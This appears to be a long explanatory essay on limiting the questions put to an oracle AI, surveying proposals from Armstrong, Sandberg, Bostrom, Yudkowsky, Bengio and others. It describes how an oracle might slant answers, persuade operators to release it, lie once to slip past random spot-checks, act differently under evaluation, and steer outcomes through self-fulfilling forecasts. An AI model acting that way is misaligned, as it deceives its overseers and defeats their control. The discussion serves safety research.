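# Restricting which questions may be put to an oracle AI

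## What an oracle AI is and why its questions might be restricted

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only permitted effect on the world is the answers it gives to questions. It has no robots, bank accounts or internet connection to act through. People put questions to it, read what comes back and decide for themselves what to do about it. Writers on the subject usually have in mind a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, because that is where the arrangement would matter most, but the definition also fits humbler things. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the calculator as a narrow oracle: it beats everyone at arithmetic and does nothing but answer. (The word also has a separate technical meaning in computability theory, as the AI-safety wiki Arbital notes in *Oracle*.)

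A question restriction is any rule about which questions people may ask an oracle AI. The rule might exclude a subject, such as human psychology, or require a committee to approve each question. Whoever writes the rule is relying on someone being able to tell a safe question from an unsafe one before seeing the answer, and most of the disagreement is about how often that is possible.

### Where the idea came from

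An oracle AI is appealing because a machine that only talks seems to have few ways to hurt anybody. The proposal was already familiar by 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that someone reinvents it "every now and then", usually with the remark that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. The entry *Oracle AI* on the forum LessWrong credits Bostrom with the name. The first long treatment was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. *Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI while remaining potentially dangerous.

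A shorter companion paper from the same Oxford group, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contains the best argument for building oracles. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis each set out to build a safe AI that acts on its own, each group would have to build in its own values, and the results would differ greatly. If they set out to build a safe oracle instead, they would all want an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. That is a much shorter specification, so it should be easier to get right. The paper offers this as a heuristic not to be taken too literally, which seems fair. But an oracle that suited all of these groups would also answer questions from any one of them, including questions about how to get rid of the others.

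Yudkowsky objected to the claim about goals. Very few of the possible replies to a hard question are correct, and a system that reliably finds them must steer its own thinking, gather information and improve its own code. He counts all of that as pursuing a goal, and pursuing a goal powerfully enough has side effects. In an extreme version given on LessWrong, the oracle works out that it could answer more accurately by turning all the matter outside its box into computers.

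A commenter named Shane proposed a more passive system under the post. It would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and halt, and people would then read predictions off the distribution. He said it would have no more desires than a file-compression program. Yudkowsky answered that a system that searches through arbitrary programs for good predictors might find one that is itself a self-improving AI. Shane said his design would search nothing so open-ended. Yudkowsky then asked whether it could infer Newton's laws. If it couldn't, he said, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle, and Shane accepted that it might. The main question between them was whether superhuman prediction is possible without something inside the predictor that behaves like an agent. That question wasn't settled in 2008, and the most ambitious current oracle programme is a bet on one answer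 to it.

### Four ways an answer can do harm

The possibility that an oracle AI might scheme is only one reason to restrict the questions put to it, because its answers can do damage in at least four ways.

- The oracle slants its answer to influence people. Asked which of two research programmes deserves funding, it names the one that would leave it with more computing power.
- The asker means harm. A reader of Yudkowsky's post supplied the shortest example: somebody types "How can I Take Over The World?" and gets an answer that works.
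- A well-meaning asker gets something dangerous. Another reader imagined a user worried about a rival's army of robots. The oracle advises, perhaps quite truthfully, that the user will lose unless he quickly runs 300,000 lines of code, and the code is an AI that acts on its own.
- The answer changes the event it predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the case of an AI whose forecast of an election ends up influencing the result.

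Some of these dangers are easier to detect from the question than others. The topic is a decent guide to whether a forecast could change its own subject, since a forecast can affect an election or a market but not an eclipse. Malicious users are harder to detect. Their wording sometimes reveals their intent, but they can also disguise it, as when a burglar asks how to test a lock. When the oracle slants its answers, the question may be perfectly innocent, so a restriction can only keep the oracle off subjects where a slant would do the most damage. Early proposals to bar questions on human psychology relied on this reasoning. The user with the robot problem is the hardest to screen for, because neither his words nor his intentions are objectionable.

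The companion paper gives some reason to take slanted answers seriously even when the oracle has no other way of acting. It reports a game in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played its gatekeepers, who were offered ten dollars if they kept him in. He talked his way out in three of five games. This is weak evidence about how trained staff would guard something they believed could kill them, but an AI might also be more persuasive than a human.

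### What a restriction can look like

A question restriction applies before the oracle produces an answer. A limit on the form of answers, such as the companion paper's suggestion that an oracle might reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", allows any question but narrows the possible replies. Physical confinement, which the same paper takes as far as a Faraday cage surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker, stops the machine from affecting the world except through its answers, so it doesn't help when an accurate answer is itself dangerous. A developer could use all three together, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends layering precautions.

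The simplest restrictions are lists. With a whitelist, the oracle answers only the listed types of question, while with a blacklist it answers everything except the listed types. Whoever writes a blacklist has to foresee every dangerous type of question, because the oracle will answer any that are left out. A whitelist blocks unforeseen types of question, but it also blocks many harmless ones, and a very strict whitelist may leave little worth asking. Arbital gives the extreme example of a machine that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the entry, it might be possible to build such a machine safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

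Questions also differ in whether they ask for a prediction or pose a problem. A prediction question asks what would happen under some condition, such as "What would happen to malaria cases if a country halved the price of bed nets?" A problem asks how to achieve a goal, such as "How can we end malaria in ten years?", and its answer is a plan or a design. Predictions look safer because the asker has to think of the intervention and the oracle only reports on it. When given a problem, the oracle chooses the means.

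Restricting the grammatical form of questions gives only weak protection, though. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could build software that repeatedly asks their proposed system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out each reply, and includes the new observations in the next question. Although each question is phrased as a request for a prediction, this loop turns a system that only answers questions into one that acts through the user's software.

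Question screening means examining a question before the oracle answers it to decide whether to allow it. A screener who sees only the question must guess what the answer will contain. Some designs therefore let the oracle compute its answer, then examine the question and answer together before release. This would catch a dangerous design that nobody could have predicted from the question. However, the dangerous design would then already exist, and a human screener would be the first to read anything the oracle may have slanted. A screener can also review everything an asker has asked before, since someone seeking a forbidden recipe may request it one harmless step at a time, and a user may assemble an agent out of predictions in the same way. Such attempts can be detected only from the sequence of questions, which an asker can break up by using a second account.

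### The oracle's return as "Scientist AI"

Leading AI companies have been focusing on agents, systems that plan and act by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, and his colleagues want to build an alternative called Scientist AI. Their 2025 paper describes two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. They say the design resembles the AI oracles of the 2012 paper. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but it could act only by stating probabilities and would have no goals.

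*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes older work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that had already been built. The paper instead proposes training the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. The key requirement is that the effects of an answer, once people have it, never reach the training process as a reward or as a reason to choose one version of the system over another. The system is trained only on a fixed body of data. A predictor trained this way may forecast what its own answers would cause, but it has no stake in what happens, which is the sense of "disinterested" in the title.

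This is a reply, in effect, to the argument of 2008. Bengio and colleagues accept that training is a powerful search and that the search might by accident turn up a predictor with an agent inside. They then try to bound the probability of that accident. In simplified notation the result reads

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group the predictors that training could start from by how well they fit the data, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the factor by which training could increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and few predictors would do so by chance. They argue that C is modest because nothing in training rewards this coordination.

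The inequality is easy to establish, but the safety claim depends on C and R being small, for which the paper gives reasons but no measurements. The proposal is also more a specification than a working system. One essential component, which would separate facts from mere claims in raw text, exists only as a list of requirements.

The guarantee concerns harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden goals, so it addresses slanted answers. The 2026 paper explicitly excludes adversarial queries, harm from mistakes that are honest and uncoordinated, and misuse by people who deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways. It deals separately with predictions that affect what they predict. The 2025 paper had already said that further measures would be needed against misuse, and its examples of what a user might ask for included bioweapon design, better explosives and propaganda tailored to an election.

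If Scientist AI works as intended, the case for screening questions gets stronger in one respect, because an honest oracle would give a terrorist a weapon design with a well-calibrated probability of success, while a deceitful one might give him a design that fails. In the 2025 version of their proposal, Bengio and colleagues include a guardrail, built from the same kind of AI, that estimates the probability of harm from a question or its answer. The system withholds the answer if that probability passes a threshold. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical measures won't be enough without law and regulation.

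### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has yet put a superintelligent oracle behind a question screen, so the evidence comes from neighbouring cases.

Arguments and thought experiments came first. One good counterexample can refute the claim that some class of question is always safe, but it doesn't show how often the failure would happen. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about refusing database queries and filtering questions to an AI. Where their assumptions hold, these theorems cover every screening method of the given kind, including those that nobody has designed. Their practical relevance depends on whether the assumptions fit a real oracle and a real asker.

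Researchers test a screen by running it on a mixture of harmful and harmless questions, then counting the harmful ones it lets through and the harmless ones it refuses. The results hold only for the models and questions tested, and they don't show well how the screen would fare against a determined person with weeks to spare. Forecasting questions allow cleaner measurement because the outcomes eventually become known. They can show how much work it takes to give a question a fixed meaning and a deadline, and whether that work makes the answers any better or safer.

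AI companies already refuse to answer the public's questions on some subjects but answer them for approved organisations. Their services therefore face real attackers, which laboratory tests mostly don't. But the companies choose what to publish, so a lack of reported failures is weak evidence that the restrictions work. Research review committees have a longer record, and their files can show how consistently people judge questions in advance and how long they take. However, those questions came from scientists who would need months or years to answer them, while an oracle might answer in seconds.

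## The first proposals: narrow questions, limited subjects and no human psychology

The first detailed advice on what to ask an oracle is in *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom addressed it to the people at the keyboard, and most of it concerns their habits. Askers should avoid long, undirected conversations with the oracle and put narrow, specific questions to it. They should favour questions whose answers people can check, understand and reverse. They should ask nothing that would give them great power, and nothing that strikes at a major ideology. (The paper also raises publishing questions or voting on them, which belongs with the record of review committees.)

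The rule about conversations is a defence against persuasion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could "guess the weaknesses of each individual" and find the argument that would make that person grant it power. Long, rambling conversations would help it do this, because people who talk for hours mention their children, their debts and their quarrels with the boss. The paper also suggests resetting the oracle after every run, so that it can't carry a long plan from one session to the next. But an operator who has grown to like the oracle over a month of sessions will still remember them after a reset.

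Narrow questions give an oracle fewer answers to choose from. "What should we do about cancer?" has thousands of truthful answers, and an oracle could steer medicine by choosing among them without lying. "Does this compound bind to this protein?" has only two possible answers, one of them false. However, someone must already have thought of the compound to ask the question.

The preference for answers that people can check, understand and reverse is harder to apply in advance, because it depends on the answer. If a farmer asks how to stop a blight, the oracle might recommend a spraying schedule, which an agronomist can explain and the farmer can try on one field and drop next season. Or it might recommend an engineered microbe that spreads by itself, which might pass every greenhouse test but could not be recalled after release. The preference works as a question restriction only if the question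 already fixes the kind of answer, as in "Which of these four spraying schedules gives the highest yield?" Plans and designs cause most of the problems here, so they need a separate section.

### Power and ideology

The rule on power addresses the danger from the people asking the questions rather than from the machine. *From Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, records his assessment that an oracle might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world, and that it offers little protection against the operator's own foolishness. Perfect obedience would not reduce either problem. If rivals even suspected the owners of asking questions about power, they would have a reason to steal the oracle, bomb it or hurry to build their own.

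Some power-seeking questions are obvious from their wording, but many are not. "Does this ceramic conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature?" is a narrow factual question that a student could check in an afternoon, yet a yes could be worth more to a government than an army division. To recognize the risk, a screener would need to know both the answer and what the asker could do with it.

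The ideology rule has some justification, because an oracle that announced the truth about a religion or a political doctrine might cause unrest, and people whose beliefs it contradicted might try to destroy it. But the rule has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to decide which doctrines count as major and which questions challenge them. Questions about the age of the Earth or the effect of a minimum wage on employment challenge some doctrines. The libertarians, communists and Kantians who could all agree on the same safe oracle would not agree on a list of protected ideologies, so the rule brings back the disagreement about values that the oracle was supposed to avoid.

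### Limiting the oracle to technical subjects

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered confining the oracle to a narrow technical field, which they thought would make it safer "if such a restriction could be verified". An inspector can verify from the log that every question was about metallurgy, but not what the oracle is able to do. A metallurgy oracle would be safer mainly because it lacked the skill to manipulate anyone, and a general system that declines to discuss other subjects still has whatever skills it had.

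One way to verify the limit is to build the system so that it contains nothing else. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, call a component that answers one kind of query a "domain-specific oracle". Their example is the computer algebra system, a program that differentiates, integrates and solves equations by rules that mathematicians supplied. They considered the question-answering products of the time poor subjects for safety analysis because the underlying methods varied so much. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, came before the recent advances in deep learning, while Wolfram Alpha drew on a large curated store of structured data. Sarma and Hay doubted that the design of language-based systems would stay stable enough to be worth analysing. Large language models have since taken over much of that work, and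 they make the limit harder to verify, because a single network contains knowledge of both metallurgy and psychology and nobody can yet locate the boundary between them.

The Oxford authors doubted that a narrow oracle was possible in human-centred fields, which they argued probably all demand general intelligence. To forecast what shoppers will do when bread gets dearer, an oracle has to know about habit, rumour, wages, the weather and the price of rice, and the list has no obvious end. An economics oracle would therefore be a general oracle that people used only for economics. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about language. He called the ability to answer any question in ordinary language "AI-complete", meaning that a builder who achieved it would have solved the problem of AI in general, and could probably also make an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions.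 That grasp would make an oracle less likely to misread people. But a subject limit can keep an oracle ignorant of people only if neither the subject nor the language of the questions requires knowledge of them.

### The ban on human psychology

One reason to restrict questions about people is that answering them could help an oracle manipulate its operators. To say what would make voters accept a fuel tax, an oracle needs a detailed model of how voters think, and the same model would help it work out what would make its operators connect it to the internet. Another concern is that if an oracle predicts behaviour by simulating minds in enough detail, the simulations might have experiences and matter morally, and it might run and delete millions of them to answer one question. In his book, Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Whether a simulation could have experiences is an open question in philosophy,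 but wrongly assuming that it couldn't might harm a very large number of simulated minds.

It is hard to decide how far the ban should extend. The answer to the earlier question about malaria and the price of bed nets depends on human behaviour, because nets only work if families buy them, hang them and sleep under them. A broad ban would exclude that question, along with nearly all of economics and every part of medicine in which patients must report pain, remember to take a pill or turn up for a vaccination. It would still allow questions about protein chemistry and astronomy.

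A narrower ban might forbid only questions that are openly about persuading people or about what a particular person will do. Questions about economics and public health would then be allowed again, but the oracle would need its detailed model of people to answer them, and the ban was meant to remove that need. The broad ban would remove it but rule out too many useful questions. Neither version does much to prevent simulations of people, because even a question that doesn't mention people can require them, such as one about the load on a bridge in 2040, which depends on where people decide to live.

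Banning questions about human psychology doesn't remove what the oracle has already learned about it. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, including love letters, advertisements and scams, and it can't do this well without learning a good deal about the writers and their readers. The ban can still stop a user from getting a manual for manipulating other people, and it keeps the oracle off a subject where operators would find it hard to notice a slanted answer. These benefits are smaller than the ones its proposers wanted, because an oracle that understands people can put a persuasive aside into an answer about an unrelated subject, such as cement.

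A developer could instead try to keep knowledge of people out of the oracle by training it only on physics data, but the questions would still reveal information about the people asking them. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the Oxford group rated limits on an oracle's input as less useful than limits on its output, because a superintelligence could deduce huge amounts from any question. It would be better than its makers at extracting information, so they couldn't estimate how much they were giving away. A run of questions about how concrete sets at minus twenty degrees, how deep radar can reach and how long diesel keeps would tell an attentive reader a lot about the askers and their plans. A system trained on no human writing also couldn't understand a question in English, so someone would have to put it in a formal language, and the subject best suited to that is mathematics.

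### Formal mathematics as the whole whitelist

The strictest whitelist anyone has worked out in detail is the one for the theorem-reporting machine on Arbital, which allows only questions about what can be proved in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. Yudkowsky reaches this design through an argument in which one person keeps adding precautions and another keeps finding holes in them.

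The optimist starts by sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link. The sceptic points out that the circuits' activity affects the radio waves that leave the chamber. The optimist then runs the AI inside layers of simulation and tells it nothing about humans, and the sceptic replies that it could infer a lot by reading its own code. The optimist cuts the answer down to a few bits, sent at a fixed time so that the delay carries no message, and proposes asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The sceptic replies that if the makers got the AI's goals wrong, it could use even that one choice to steer the future towards a hostile AI built later.

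In the last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI writes a proof, which nobody reads. A simple program checks the proof line by line and outputs 1 if every step follows from the axioms and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the machine. The sceptic agrees that the complete system might work but says it is now useless.

A sound checker makes the oracle safer because it accepts only valid proofs, so an answer of 1 is true even if the AI wants to deceive people. Nobody has to trust the AI's goals or catch it lying, and nobody reads its prose.

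The other output, 0, means much less. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a LessWrong post about a weaker system of axioms, explains why, and its argument also works for set theory. If a computer program eventually halts, the axioms can prove it, because a proof can write out every step of the run. A machine that always answered provability questions correctly could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Any real device must sometimes fail, so a 0 means only that the AI did not produce a proof. It may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it. An AI that wanted to influence mathematics could do so by choosing which truths to reveal, though it could never make its operators believe a false one.

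In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers what people could do with such a device. He asks which program you could write so that knowing whether it halts would be most useful to civilisation, and whether anyone could solve global warming or cure cancer that way. Yudkowsky's sceptic makes the same complaint about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Learning that it has a proof would please mathematicians but wouldn't save anyone. Yudkowsky allows that some branches of mathematics might have been decades ahead with such a box. He thinks his own institute, which studies the theory of safe AI, would have been ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorem to state. If the AI could suggest theorems as well, it could again convey much more information, and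 a framework it proposed for building AI might contain a trap.

"Useless" here depends on a demanding standard. Yudkowsky assumes that others will soon build powerful AI without such care, so he considers a cautious design worthwhile only if it can help prevent the resulting disaster. A reader who doubts that assumption might be satisfied with two centuries of mathematical progress in a few years.

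A mathematics-only rule can also allow harmful questions. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes, each typically 1,024 binary digits long, and on the difficulty of recovering them. "The first binary digit of the smaller prime factor of this number is 1" is a mathematical statement, and either it or its opposite has a proof. The same is true for each of the other digits. Someone with 1,024 such statements, and an oracle strong enough to prove the true ones, could work out the secret key from which statements were proved. (If thermite destroys each machine after one answer, this would take 1,024 machines.) None of these questions mentions a person, a bank or a password, but the answers could still have large effects on people.

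Existing mathematical software also shows that a narrow field doesn't guarantee right answers. A computer algebra system asked for the integral of xⁿ will usually return xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), which fails when n is −1. A person doing homework might spot the exception, but a larger program that uses the formula in its next step might not. Sarma and Hay argue that such flaws aren't very dangerous when people use the tool as intended, but that a more capable AI containing it might exploit them to give its user answers that are hard to verify. They want developers to combine computer algebra systems with theorem provers, programs that accept a result only when each step follows from stated axioms. This would make the narrow tool more reliable, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which questions to ask.

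### Questions people could answer themselves

A more permissive rule allows questions on any subject, as long as people could in principle answer them without the oracle. The benefit of the oracle is then that it answers them faster. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, based a confinement protocol on a strict form of this rule. A "safe question" has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and humans could work out the right one themselves. A panel of experts can review the question to confirm this. He claimed only that confinement might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from the system.

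His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and no idea which is better. Suppose that exactly one of them works. If she picks at random, she is equally likely to have a cure after three years or after six, an average of four and a half. An honest oracle would reduce that to three years, and a lying one would increase it to six. At worst, the lie delays the cure by eighteen months compared with picking at random, but she still finds it. Few other restrictions make it possible to calculate how much harm a dishonest oracle can do.

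But the number depends on the two options being otherwise alike. If one cure works but also causes dementia thirty years later, the oracle can send her to that one, and the panel that approved the question would not have known about the dementia. The options are "equally likely" only as far as the humans know. The effect grows quickly across many questions. Someone who makes twenty such choices by coin toss has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of making any particular combination of choices. An oracle that answers all twenty questions can produce the combination it prefers every time, even though people might have made each individual choice without it. The panel would have to judge the whole sequence, with no way of knowing which combination is dangerous.

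The Oxford group used the same idea for a different purpose, to estimate how trustworthy an oracle is. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* they proposed asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, and then exhaustively checking about a thousand of the answers. The checkers must pick these at random after the oracle has answered, because it may recognise special test questions and be truthful only on those. The group thought this would give a pretty good estimate, however many questions people had asked.

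The arithmetic partly supports them. If a fraction p of all the answers is wrong, the chance that a thousand randomly chosen ones are all right is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.3% this comes to about 5%. So checkers who find no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 0.3%, and this bound is almost the same whether the oracle has answered ten thousand questions or ten million. That is very good evidence that the oracle is not careless and does not lie often. Checking only a hundred answers would lower the bound to just about 3%.

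An oracle with a plan may need to lie only once. Suppose it answers a million questions and lies in just one answer, about the safety of a reactor. If checkers verify 1,000 answers chosen at random, the chance that their sample includes the lie is 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of catching it, they would need to check 950,000 answers, which would defeat the purpose of having an oracle. Even checking 1,000 would take 83 years of work if each answer took one person a month to verify.

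The Oxford group also suggested a check that avoids this work: putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie then succeeds only if all the oracles tell the same one. The group thought the check would work best if the oracles differed a lot and didn't know each other's motives. It helps most when a question has many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so two dishonest oracles would agree on it without conspiring.

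Checking takes far less work if people choose questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. *From Superintelligence* lists this among the ways Bostrom saw to get some use out of an untrusted oracle. The secret primes are an extreme case, since a laptop can quickly confirm by multiplication what nobody can work out by hand. With such questions, operators could check every answer instead of a sample. Aaronson's genie extends the idea beyond mathematics. It may answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person without requiring them to trust the genie. If asked whether a famous painting is a forgery, it might name the drawer that holds the forger's receipts.

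Such a rule would allow questions about history, crime and perhaps biology, and a single planted falsehood would no longer go unnoticed. It works much less well for forecasts, because the evidence doesn't exist until the event has happened. It also doesn't work for a question like "Is this drug safe for thirty years?", because people would have to wait most of the thirty years to check the answer.

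## Questions about the oracle itself, and predictions that change what they predict

Besides being hard to check, a forecast can help cause the event it predicts. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail this month and newspapers print the prediction, depositors will queue to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail for that reason alone.

A self-referential question is one about the oracle, or one whose true answer depends on what the oracle says. This covers both the bank example and "Do you want to get out of your box?" The public would lose almost nothing from a ban on questions about the oracle, but a ban on every question whose true answer depends on what the oracle says would remove most forecasts about people. The reasons for the two bans also differ.

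### Questions about the oracle and other AIs

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended the narrow ban in *Thinking inside the box*. It covers questions about the oracle's workings, aims and future answers, and any question the oracle could answer only by simulating another AI.

Asking an oracle about its aims tells the operators very little, because an oracle that wants to leave its box will deny it, just as one with no such wish would. Questions about its workings can do more damage, because people may act on the reply. *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a LessWrong thread that collected suggestions for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes a proposal to ask what would make the oracle safer to operate. An honest reply could be more useful than anything else the oracle produced, but if the reply were dishonest, the operators would be making changes that the oracle had designed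 for its own purposes.

If the operators ask what the oracle will say about oil prices tomorrow, it can make any reply true by repeating it tomorrow. Other questions about the oracle's own answers have no true answer. For example, both "yes" and "no" would be false answers to "Will you answer no to this question?" The rule about other AIs addresses a more practical worry. A detailed enough simulation of a hostile AI is a hostile AI running on the oracle's hardware, and the oracle's answer may pass some of the hostile AI's output to the operators.

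To judge how far to trust an oracle's account of itself, operators could compare its self-reports with its behaviour in tests. But Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, point to evidence that current AI systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it. They also warn that goals nobody specified may not show up in a system's stated outputs. A good record in tests is therefore weak support for what an oracle reports about its aims.

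Operators can learn some facts about an oracle without asking it. One participant in the LessWrong thread wanted to send the oracle a batch of questions, starting with "What is 1+1?" and including whether it would use more than one watt or more than a billion operations, and to ask which it would answer first. Any reply except the sum would be a warning. Another participant objected that the warning would come too late, since asking would already have caused the trouble. The operators could measure most of the oracle's resource use with an electricity meter and a timer. Measuring energy use doesn't solve everything, though. When someone else suggested adding "consuming no more than 100 kWh" to each question, a critic replied that this is enough energy to create a new entity that could do the work and bring back the answer.

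The narrow ban gives up a lot because it rules out questions about AI security. The Oxford authors wanted the oracle to help with AI security, and a question about how to keep other AIs safe is a question about other AIs. A commenter in the LessWrong thread went further and saw little point in any question except how to prevent a hostile AI or build a friendly one. Yudkowsky took a similar view of his theorem box. On that view, the ban removes the main reason for having an oracle.

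A compromise is to allow questions about AI when people can check the answer without trusting the oracle. One suggestion in the same thread is that anyone who asks for a provably friendly AI should also ask for a machine-checkable proof. The compromise would permit "Can this program ever write outside its allotted memory?" and exclude "Would our rival's system attack us?" It seems the best version of the narrow ban, but it has the same problem as the theorem-proving box, because people must first work out which theorem would show that an AI is safe.

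### Forecasts that people act on

Ordinary cases motivate the wide ban. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, imagine someone who asks a question-answering system for a stock's price one week ahead, in order to trade on it. Everyone who hears the answer will factor it into their trades, which may be enough to make an otherwise correct forecast wrong. They worry more about predictions that make themselves true. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may go bankrupt as a result.

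Everitt and his colleagues at DeepMind represent the arrangement as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. The answer affects the world because people read it. The state of the world determines whether the answer was correct, and correctness determines the system's reward. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. Here such a chain starts at the state of the world, which the system can influence through its answers, so it has both a motive and a means to issue self-fulfilling prophecies. The theorem covers what the arrangement makes possible. Whether a particular trained system acts on the incentive depends on how strong the effect is and on what the system has learned.

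A screener could refuse every question whose answer might change the outcome it predicts, but it would then refuse many useful forecasts, because people usually ask for a forecast so that they can act on it. A town asks how many residents a flood will drown so that it can evacuate them, and a good evacuation makes the number wrong. The screener would also need to know who will read the answer, because a wheat price forecast moves the market if every grain trader reads it but not if only one farmer does.

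In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a looser rule for an oracle that picks its answer from a short list. A question is acceptable if the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best after it has answered. They call such questions "top answer preserving". Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote, but a published prediction of her victory would cut that to 55%. "Who will win?" is acceptable because she wins either way, even though publication would change the true answer to "What share will she get?" They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

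This rule would allow many useful forecasts that the wide ban would block. To apply it, however, the screener must estimate how people would react to each possible answer. For a close election or a shaky bank, making that estimate may be as hard as answering the original question.

### Answers that stay true after people read them

Refusing isn't the only option, because a forecaster can take the reaction into account beforehand. For a question about the probability of an event, let g(p) be the probability that results from announcing p. This is the reaction function. If announcing a 30% chance of a strike makes managers improve their offer, and the chance drops to 20%, then g(0.3) = 0.2. A self-consistent answer is one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted to it:

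p = g(p)

Social scientists argued for decades about whether such an answer need exist. Oskar Morgenstern denied in 1928 that correct public prediction was possible in general. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Simon (1954) with proving that one exists under fairly mild conditions. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which can be shown for a single probability by graphing g in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, since no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, since none is above 1. If g has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

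If g does jump, there may be no such answer. For example, a pupil might revise only when told that his chance of passing an exam is under 50%. His chance is 80% if he revises and 30% if he doesn't. Announcing any number below 50% therefore makes his chance 80%, and announcing 50% or more makes it 30%, so no announced number is correct.

Having several self-consistent answers can be a worse problem than having none. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Heitzig makes up a reaction function, which gives the actual chance of success for each announced chance. Three answers come true when announced: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The answer 0.8 is unstable, because announcing 0.75 leads to about 0.74 and announcing 0.85 leads to about 0.855. Small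 errors around 0.8 therefore grow, while those around 0.1 and 0.9 shrink. If the oracle announces nothing, the chance of success is 0.4.

An oracle could honestly tell the founder either 0.1 or 0.9, because its answer affects her startup's chances. The startup will probably fail if she hears 0.1 and succeed if she hears 0.9, and her question doesn't determine which answer the oracle should give. Heitzig argues that a capable system could learn to influence outcomes through whatever rule it uses to choose, perhaps because it has come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict.

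Rewarding accuracy doesn't settle the choice. A common penalty for a probability forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the founder hears 0.1 and the chance becomes 0.1, the average penalty is 0.09. It is also 0.09 if she hears 0.9, and 0.16 if she hears 0.8. This penalty therefore gives the oracle no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9. In Heitzig's formula, announcing 0 leaves a 5% chance of success and announcing 1 leaves 95%, so the average penalty in both cases is only 0.05. An oracle trained on this penalty, with its forecasts public, would learn to tell the founder that she is certain to fail or certain to succeed. Both statements are false, but they score better than accurate forecasts because they push the outcome closer to certainty. A logarithmic penalty would make a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 too risky, but the oracle would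 still gain by moving its forecast slightly from 0.1 or 0.9 towards the nearer extreme.

### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody ever read its answer, and its reward depends on how well it predicts that. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it on the pessimistic assumption that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that it values release above every other reward. The procedure has four steps.

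1. The operators ask about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody has yet seen.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare, and the oracle can't tell in advance whether it will happen.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
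4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the share price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is the accuracy score, and I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke require S to be a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that the oracle maximises its expected score by stating the average value it really expects. The squared penalty has this property as long as the answer can't affect the outcome. The expected penalty is then the variance of F, which the oracle can't change, plus the square of the gap between its answer and the average of F, and the oracle removes the gap by answering with the average.

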